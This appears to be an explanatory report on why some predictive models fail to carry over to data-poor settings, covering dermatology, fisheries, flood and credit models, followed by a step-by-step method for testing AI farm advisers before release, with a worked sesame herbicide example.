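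The Fitzpatrick scale, the usual label for skin tone, is also questionable. Its six types are based on how skin reacts to the sun, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that the scale was not meant to measure skin tone in general and that researchers doubt it gives repeatable results. The same review says that Diverse Dermatology Images, a collection made to include more skin tones, is still small. Artificial images may not fill the gap, since image generators can also under-represent dark skin or produce pictures that are unreliable for diagnosis.

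The melanoma review also reports that an algorithm trained mainly on East Asian patients did poorly on White Americans, so dark skin may not be the whole problem. The failure looks like ordinary distribution shift, and more images of the underrepresented group should help.

In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, Aggarwal (2021) trained one model on images of skin types 1 to 3 and another on the same number of images of types 4 and 5 to test whether they would be equally accurate. Both had to distinguish melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, a more common and less dangerous skin cancer. The model trained on lighter skin did better. Aggarwal suggests that these diseases vary more in appearance on darker skin and stand out less from the surrounding skin, so a model may need more images of dark skin to do equally well.

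The experiment was very small, with about 150 images per group, and Aggarwal says a larger sample is needed to see whether the result holds. The models only had to tell two cancers apart, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would mistake a cancer for a harmless mole. Still, the result is consistent with the credit finding that giving two groups equal weight in training does not make the predictions equally good if one group's records are less informative.

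As of 2025, general-purpose models hadn't removed the gap either. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The model was significantly less accurate at identifying melanoma on skin types 3 to 6. Newer models may do better, but testing them would require more labelled images of dark skin.

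### Fish stocks known only from catches

A full assessment of a fish stock combines catch data with other evidence, such as surveys in which a research vessel fishes the same waters in the same way each year. Most of the world's stocks lack enough data for this. For many of them, officials have only the weight of fish landed each year, so scientists have developed catch-only methods to estimate the state of the stock from those figures.

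The difficulty shows up in the simplest model of a fish population:

yearly growth = r × B × (1 − B/K)

Here B is the current weight of the stock, K is its weight with no fishing, and r is its growth rate when fish are few. Suppose K is 1,000 tonnes, r is 0.5, and boats land 105 tonnes every year. A stock of 700 tonnes grows by 0.5 × 700 × 0.3, or 105 tonnes, so it stays the same size. A stock of 300 tonnes grows by 0.5 × 300 × 0.7, which is also 105 tonnes. The catch records are identical, but the first stock is healthy and the second is overfished.

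The smaller stock is also at much greater risk of collapse. If a bad year reduces the larger stock to 650 tonnes, it grows by about 114 tonnes the next year and recovers. If the smaller one falls to 250 tonnes, it grows by only 94, which is less than the catch, and it will keep shrinking until it collapses unless the boats catch less.

Catch-only methods use outside information to distinguish between these possibilities. Some assume that fishing effort rises and falls in a typical pattern. Others use data from well-studied stocks to relate the shape of a catch history to the state of the stock, much as a crop model trained in one country is applied in another. Researchers have tested these methods on fully assessed stocks by giving them only the catch data and comparing their estimates with the full assessments. The estimates have generally been poor, and scientists have warned against relying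 on them, although agencies with nothing better still use them.

The data may also be skewed, because stocks with full assessments tend to be large. A method trained on them may not suit a small coastal fishery with a different history. The choice of method also affects global estimates. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization put the share of overfished stocks at 34.2% in 2017, while other scientists, using different methods on the same public catch data, estimated about two-thirds.

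In the example, a record of the catch per hour would distinguish the two stocks if the boats and methods had stayed the same, because boats would catch fish less than half as fast from the 300-tonne stock as from the 700-tonne one. More years of catch data alone would not have separated them. More recent work has found that adding evidence of how hard boats were fishing, especially from periods of heavy fishing, makes it substantially easier to classify a stock correctly.

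### Why some models carry over

One explanation for the difference between rivers and the other cases is that a model carries over more easily when the same physics applies everywhere and people can measure the outcome soon and cheaply. Rivers fit both conditions well, because water runs downhill in Kenya as it does in Germany and a gauge measures the result every day. The flood model also had 152,259 gauge-years of data, whereas Adjei's maize models, which failed across borders, had 6,404 yields. Maize yields also depend on seed, fertiliser and weeding, which farmers decide and satellites mostly can't detect.

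Credit and fisheries models do badly where their inputs contain too little information, even if the same rule applies everywhere. The same signs seem to predict default in every group of borrowers, but a thin credit file doesn't contain enough information for a good prediction. The same growth equation can describe fish stocks in different seas, but a list of catches is also too little to go on. The flood model has an advantage because global weather data cover rivers without gauges, though these data are probably less accurate in places with few weather stations.

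| Case | Does the same rule hold everywhere? | Are the inputs as good where data are thin? | When does the outcome become known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | Largely | Mostly | Within days, at gauged rivers |
| Credit | Apparently | No, files are thinner | Within two years or so, if the person gets a loan |
| Skin disease | The biology does, but the appearance varies | Often not | After a biopsy |
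| Fish stocks | Growth does, but fishing habits vary | No, only the catch | After surveys at sea |
| Maize yields | Only partly | The images are, but records of farm practice are not | Once or twice a year |

Outcomes that are quick and cheap to observe supply more training data and reveal mistakes sooner, though they don't make one place more like another. A village on an ungauged river gets neither benefit directly. It depends on measurements from other rivers, and people in Babahoyo can't get a river record to check forecasts against.

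The effect of adding distant data is a more direct sign of whether the same rule applies in different places. Training on many basins has improved river predictions, while pooling the two groups made almost no difference for credit. Adding American fields usually made the crop classifier worse on Goyal and colleagues' Indian smallholdings.

The explanation also fits some differences within farming. Crop maps lose less accuracy abroad than yield models do, probably because a crop's seasonal pattern of greening depends more on plant biology and less on management than its yield does. Forecasts of the monsoon's arrival should also carry over fairly well, since they are based on physics and farmers learn within weeks whether they were right. Pesticide advice should carry over least well because it depends on local pests and rules.

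The sectors' results differ partly because researchers define success differently. Nearing and colleagues count their flood model as a success because it beats an existing system, while researchers in credit and medicine look for equal accuracy across groups. The flood model also fails to achieve equal accuracy, with an F1 score in South America less than half of that in the Southwest Pacific. Judged against an existing system, XGBoost was a success in credit, because it predicted minority applicants' defaults much better than VantageScore did.

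Five cases with different measures can't settle the matter, and a comparison within one sector would be more convincing. On a river with a large dam, the flow depends partly on when an operator opens the gates, and operators follow different rules in different places. If the flood model carries over because rivers share the same physics, it should do worse on dammed rivers than on free-flowing ones of similar size and climate.

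## Testing a system before farmers rely on it

Gauge readings show within days whether a flood forecast was right, but many mistakes in farm advice are never discovered, so developers have to look for them before release. The steps below draw on survey sampling, hospital AI and existing farm services, and each can reveal a problem that an ordinary accuracy score would miss.

| Step | Hidden problem it can reveal |
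|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision and the cost of each error | A high average score that includes a few ruinous mistakes |
| 2. Draw a random local test set | Crops and farmers missing from the developer's data |
| 3. Compare with a simple rule and with current advice | A score that a fixed answer would match |
| 4. Split results by crop, place, language and gender | Groups for whom the system works badly |
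| 5. Check for shortcuts and false confidence | Right answers for the wrong reasons, and wrong answers that look certain |
| 6. Have local agronomists judge harm separately | Helpful-sounding advice that damages crops or people |
| 7. Run a silent trial for a season | Faults in live photographs, recordings and forecasts |
| 8. Release to a few farmers, with a human check and a stop rule | Advice that farmers misread or can't follow |
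| 9. Keep monitoring | Accuracy that falls as the model, pests or users change |

### The cost of each error

The accuracy a system needs depends on what farmers do with its answers. In the example of 1,000 farmers who each photograph a plant, 19 of the test's 68 disease alarms were right. Suppose a spray costs $10 and saves $50 worth of crop if the plant is diseased. Spraying after every alarm would cost $680 and save $950, so the farmers would gain $270 in total even though most of the alarms were wrong. If the spray cost $20, they would lose $410 in total.

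Some errors, such as advice that poisons the person spraying, cannot sensibly be given a monetary value. Testers can instead set a limit on these errors, for example by failing any system that recommends a banned pesticide even once.

Testers should write down the pass mark before they see any results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to lower it. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI model that examines ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which have a blockage that will need surgery. The clinicians thought a missed blockage was worse than a false alarm, so the team set the model's cut-off to catch 90% of blocked kidneys.

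### A random sample of farmers

A team in Kenya could draw a probability sample of farmers by choosing villages at random, listing every household in each, including those without a phone, and drawing five households at random from each list. Taking names from the national register of farmers would be quicker but would leave out anyone who never registered.

The team records each selected farmer asking, in her own language, the question she most wants answered that day, then plays the recording to the AI adviser. An agronomist who has seen her plot writes down what a good answer must contain. To test a photo diagnosis or a crop map, the team would write down the actual disease or crop instead.

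Questions from a service's own log are cheaper, but developers often select them for purposes other than testing. Digital Green prioritizes the roughly 20% of question types that make up 70% of its traffic, along with new topics and questions where the model was unsure. Singh and colleagues used these questions to build training data, and the selection suits that purpose. A model's score on such questions doesn't measure the share of all farmers' questions it answers well.

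The number of cases needed for a given margin of error is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected accuracy and e is the margin of error. To estimate an accuracy of 80% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025, or about 246 independent cases. With five fields per village and ρ at 0.4, each field adds less information than an independent case, so the number rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, to about 640 fields in 128 villages. With 50 fields per village, the tester would need about 5,070 fields and would still have to visit about 100 villages.

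Minor crops need their own sample. If 2% of farmers grow sesame, a random draw of 640 farmers would include only about 13 sesame growers. The team can record each household's crops when listing the village, draw extra sesame growers from those lists, and give sesame growers a 2% weight in the overall score.

Detecting rare, dangerous errors takes larger samples. If 1% of a system's answers are dangerous, there is about a 5% chance that 300 randomly chosen questions will produce none. Finding no dangerous answers in 300 questions therefore doesn't rule out a rate near 1%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after such a result is 3 divided by the number of independent questions. If the 300 questions included five from each village, and dangerous answers had a within-village correlation (ρ) of 0.4, the sample would be equivalent to about 115 independent questions and the limit would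 be 2.6%.

### Comparisons and breakdowns

A score means little without something to compare it with. A yield model could be compared with predicting the district average every time, a photo diagnosis tool with always naming the most common disease, and a chat adviser with a one-page leaflet. Adjei's best maize model, for example, barely beat the national averages on a random split of the data.

Testers should also put the same questions to the people farmers ask now. For many farmers that is a shopkeeper who sells pesticides. An AI system that gives worse advice than a good agronomist could still be better than the shopkeeper, but even a score of 80% could be lower than the local extension officer's.

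The precision of a breakdown depends on the number of cases in each group. A quarter of the sample has twice the margin of error, so a group of about 60 farmers gives a figure accurate to about 10 points. Splitting 640 farmers by four crops, five districts, three languages and gender at once would leave about five in each of the 120 groups. It makes more sense to report each split separately, choose in advance the few combinations that matter most, such as women who grow minor crops, and sample more farmers from those groups.

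Kwong and colleagues report that their final kidney model found 100% of the blocked kidneys in girls, with an interval of 100% to 100%, but that part of the test included only six such kidneys. A model that misses nearly four in ten blockages would still find all six about 5% of the time.

### Shortcuts and false confidence

Testers can hide the leaf in a photograph and see whether the model still identifies the disease. They can check a crop map by training a classifier on location alone and seeing how close its score comes to the map's.

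Testers can check a chat adviser by changing one detail that should change the answer, such as the crop, and comparing the replies. If the adviser gives the same herbicide plan for soybeans and sesame, it is probably ignoring the crop. They can also leave out a detail, such as the crop, and count how often the adviser asks for it. *Asking the right question* (Jones-Garcia, Singaraju and colleagues, 2026) includes adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, among three methods for evaluating farm advisers. Adversarial tests are good at finding faults, but they don't show how often farmers would encounter those faults.

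Testers should also compare the system's confidence with how often it is right. If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, the developer should not use that confidence to decide which answers need a human check. For a crop map, the developer can also publish the area of applicability, which is where conditions are similar enough to the training data for the model's measured accuracy to be expected to hold.

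### Harm and helpfulness

A single quality grade can hide a dangerous answer. In Ghana, Li and colleagues scored safety and helpfulness separately. A reply passes on safety only if it follows every pesticide rule. Its helpfulness score is the share of useful elements it contains, such as the dose, the dilution and the safety instructions. A reply that has all the useful elements but recommends an unregistered product therefore scores 100% for helpfulness and zero for safety, whereas a combined grade might give it 80%.

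Digital Green's reviewers have a good procedure for keeping grades consistent. Two people independently score the same 20% of answers. If they differ by more than one point on any of five qualities, a senior agronomist decides. Another 10% of each reviewer's queue is answers that already have a score, which shows whether reviewers are becoming stricter or more lenient over time. Reviewers agreed on more than 90% of doses and application rates, but less often on questions of practice, such as whether to use organic or chemical control.

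The reviewers leave out answers that recommend banned pesticides or omit required safety instructions. That is right for training data, but a test should count those answers. Graders should not know whether an answer came from the AI, an officer or the leaflet. People should judge harm, because model judges can be unreliable on individual answers.

### A silent season

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while the people making the decisions can't see its output. The method is most common in hospitals. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

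The kidney model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random split of its original data. When Kwong and colleagues ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. It met its target of finding 90% of blocked kidneys only because it labelled every kidney as blocked.

The team first suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and a larger share of their blockages were on the right side. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.85. The retrained model scored 0.91 on a further group of patients, a more trustworthy figure because the team had not used those patients to find the fault. A plant-disease model could fail in the same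 way if farmers sent photographs through a chat app that compresses them.

A farm helpline could run a silent trial by sending each question to both its staff and the AI adviser. Callers would hear only the staff's answers, and agronomists would later score both. The trial should last a season because farmers ask about sowing, weeds and harvest at different times. A six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London covered 1,052 admissions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* gives the results month by month, which can show whether accuracy is drifting.

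The log should include cases that never got an answer. Campanella and colleagues list missing images, failed runs, cases that the system fails to pick up and results that arrive too late to use. For a phone adviser, a late answer might be one that is ready only after the farmer has hung up.

A silent trial doesn't replace the local test set, because helpline callers are not a random sample of farmers. It also can't show how farmers would react to the advice. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), even medicine has no formal guidelines for silent trials, and some trials have measured things of no clinical use. A farming trial could make the same mistake by measuring how many words an answer shares with a manual.

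### Limited release and monitoring

Next, a small group of farmers gets the advice, with an extension officer reading each risky answer before it goes out. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with preset stopping criteria when a language model's output directly affects what users do.

Suppose the rule is to stop the system if officers find three dangerous drafts among the first 300. If 2% of the system's drafts are dangerous, the rule will stop it about 94% of the time. If the rate is only one in 300, the rule will stop it by mistake about 8% of the time. The developer should also decide beforehand who can switch the system off, and what must happen before anyone switches it on again.

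Human review works only if officers notice bad drafts, which gets harder after they have read hundreds of good ones. The developer can test this by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and counting how many the officers catch.

Phoning farmers a few days later shows what they understood and did. *Beyond the model*, by R. Kpodo and colleagues, describes a PxD app in which users tapped the words for temperature, prices and language, but only the icons beside them worked. Testing the app's answers alone would not have revealed this problem.

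Many sources recommend monitoring a system after release, but few specify how to do it. The review *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a survey of implementation frameworks in which 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. It finds that standards are still incomplete on how often to review a system and what results should trigger action.

A service could have an agronomist review 100 randomly chosen answers a month. If the share of dangerous answers rose to 2%, a monthly sample would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. At 0.5%, the chance would be 39%, so a smaller problem could go unnoticed for several months. The service should also track its inputs, such as the mix of crops, languages and phone cameras. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports that monitoring a model's performance alone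 is a poor way to detect changes in its inputs, and that detection depends heavily on sample size.

### A herbicide adviser for sesame

Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to release a chat adviser that answers sesame growers' questions about weeds. The dollar values and test results here are made up to illustrate the method. A useful answer is worth $20 to a grower, a vague one is worth nothing, and a dangerous one costs the grower $600 in lost crop.

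The ministry collects one question from a sesame grower in each of 300 randomly chosen villages. It puts the questions to the adviser and to local pesticide dealers, and checks what a one-page leaflet would tell each grower. Agronomists grade the answers without knowing their source. Of the 300 questions, 200 are about clearing land before sowing or about grass weeds. The other 100 are about broad-leaved weeds in a growing crop, which are harder because sesame is broad-leaved too.

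| Type of question | Source | Useful answers | Dangerous answers | Average value per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sowing, or grass weeds (200) | Adviser | 150 | 0 | $15 |
| | Dealers | 100 | 2 | $4 |
| | Leaflet | 50 | 0 | $5 |
| Broad-leaved weeds in the crop (100) | Adviser | 50 | 3 | −$8 |
| | Dealers | 30 | 2 | −$6 |
| | Leaflet | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The adviser's answers on broad-leaved weeds lose an average of $8 each (50% of $20 minus 3% of $600, or $10 − $18). Averaged over all 300 questions, the adviser is worth $7.33 per question, compared with $3.33 for the leaflet and $0.67 for the dealers. A ministry that looked only at those overall averages would release the adviser for every type of question, including those about broad-leaved weeds.

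The breakdown supports a different decision. The adviser gave no dangerous answers to the 200 easier questions, so the highest plausible rate of dangerous answers is about 1.5%. Even at that rate, the adviser would be worth $6 per question ($15 − $9), slightly more than the leaflet. The ministry can run a silent trial and then a limited release for these questions.

The adviser gave three dangerous answers to 100 questions about broad-leaved weeds, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.6% and 8.5%. Its value on these questions could then be anywhere from −$41 to $6. The best estimate is a loss, so when the adviser recognises one of these questions, the ministry should have it reply with the leaflet's advice to weed by hand and refer the grower to an officer. This restriction raises the average value over all 300 questions from $7.33 to $10. The silent trial would have to show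 that the adviser reliably recognises these questions, because any it missed could still get a dangerous answer.

If officers have time, they could check the adviser's drafts on broad-leaved weeds instead. If they caught four out of five dangerous drafts, the rate of dangerous advice reaching farmers would fall from 3% to 0.6%, and the average value would rise to about $6, minus the cost of the officers' time. The ministry would first need to measure how many they catch.

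The same test results would justify a different decision if errors cost more or less. If the worst mistakes cost $60, as poorly timed irrigation might, the adviser would be worth about $5 per question on the harder topic even at the highest plausible error rate, and the ministry could release it for both topics. If they cost $1,500 because the fields were larger, the adviser could be worth −$7.50 per question on the easier topic at the highest plausible error rate. The ministry should then withhold it until it had answered about 450 random questions on that topic without giving a dangerous answer, which would be enough to show that it beats the leaflet.

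The closest real evidence comes from Digital Green, which checked answers to 200 pesticide questions. It found few contradictions of expert advice, and at most two were severe for either the untuned or the fine-tuned models, meaning the dose was more than double the recommended one. The test covered pesticides in general, and nobody measured how many answers would have killed a crop. Real rates for a minor crop could be higher or lower than the ones assumed here.

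### What existing guidance recommends

Minkoff, Balasubramanian and colleagues write that there is still no widely accepted way to assess how accurate, relevant or trustworthy AI farm advisers are. Several groups have proposed parts of such a method.

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) draws on 30 experts and covers farm advisers. It divides evaluation into four levels: whether the system performs as intended, whether people keep using it, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether it improves outcomes such as income. The minimum for the first level is a test set of 30 to 50 items, expert review, two or three measures of success (at least one for safety), and pass marks set before deployment.

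Fifty questions is a sensible minimum for finding obvious faults, but it is too few for a decision about herbicides. A random sample of 50 measures an accuracy of 80% only to within about 11 points, and even if none of the 50 answers is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be about 6%. The playbook's policy brief calls for questions that represent diverse uses, but it does not explain how to sample them, weight errors by how serious they are, or give a rule for stopping.

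Guidance from CGIAR and its partners focuses more on who benefits. Kpodo and colleagues, who include researchers from CGIAR's rice institute and PxD, recommend testing the model, the whole system and the process around it, such as how human experts oversee the system. They also recommend measuring ease of use, trust and adoption for each gender and social group.

Collis and colleagues advise teams to deploy early because real users reveal problems that don't surface during development. This is good advice for screens, menus and language, but risky for pesticide doses, because users can't report an error they don't recognise.

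The guides disagree about when to run a randomised trial. Precision Development's *Evaluating AI for Learning* calls a randomised trial or another impact evaluation an essential final step before delivery at scale. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* warns funders not to demand one too early. FarmerChat had already reached about 1.6 million farmers in six countries while its trials were still running, according to the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote. About seven in ten of the users surveyed in Kenya said they had acted on its advice, which is encouraging if the advice is good but also means that many farmers would act on bad advice.

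### Cost, updates and the harm of waiting

Testing is expensive for a small organisation. In the sesame example, two agronomists who each graded all 900 answers at five minutes per answer would need 150 hours in total, and visiting 300 villages would cost much more. The restriction that resulted from the test was worth $2.67 per question, or about $27,000 over 10,000 questions but only $1,300 over 500. A service with 500 users probably can't justify the full test alone. Several services could share one set of questions and reference answers, and a funder could pay for it. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* proposes four investments funders could make to improve AI evaluation.

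The questions and the agronomists' notes remain useful even though, as developers also object, the model may be out of date by the time a season-long test ends. When a new version arrives, a program can rerun the 300 stored questions and pick out the answers in which a chemical, dose or date has changed, so the agronomists have to read only those. The team should replace some of the questions each season, because a developer who keeps adjusting a system to the same 300 will eventually get a good score that doesn't carry over to new questions.

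Developers can also run new versions silently while farmers use the old one, so a silent trial doesn't have to stop all improvement. For impact evaluations, IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* suggests measuring the effect once, testing later changes against each other in smaller experiments, and repeating the full evaluation when enough has changed. A large change to the model would still need a new check for dangerous answers, because small experiments are unlikely to detect rare ones.

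The strongest objection is that waiting also does harm. In the sesame example, growers who take the easier questions to dealers get $4 of value per question, compared with about $15 from the adviser. If they have 10,000 such questions during the silent season, the delay costs them about $110,000, a loss that a ministry would miss if it counted only the dangerous answers.

The length of a silent trial should depend on how much damage bad advice could do. Poor advice about storing grain in dry bags is unlikely to ruin anyone, so a developer could release the system for that topic after a few weeks of silent trial. For herbicide questions, an officer can check answers before growers see them while the silent trial continues, which gives growers some of the benefit without exposing them to every error. Where there are too few officers to check every answer, they should start with the questions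 where a mistake could kill the crop.
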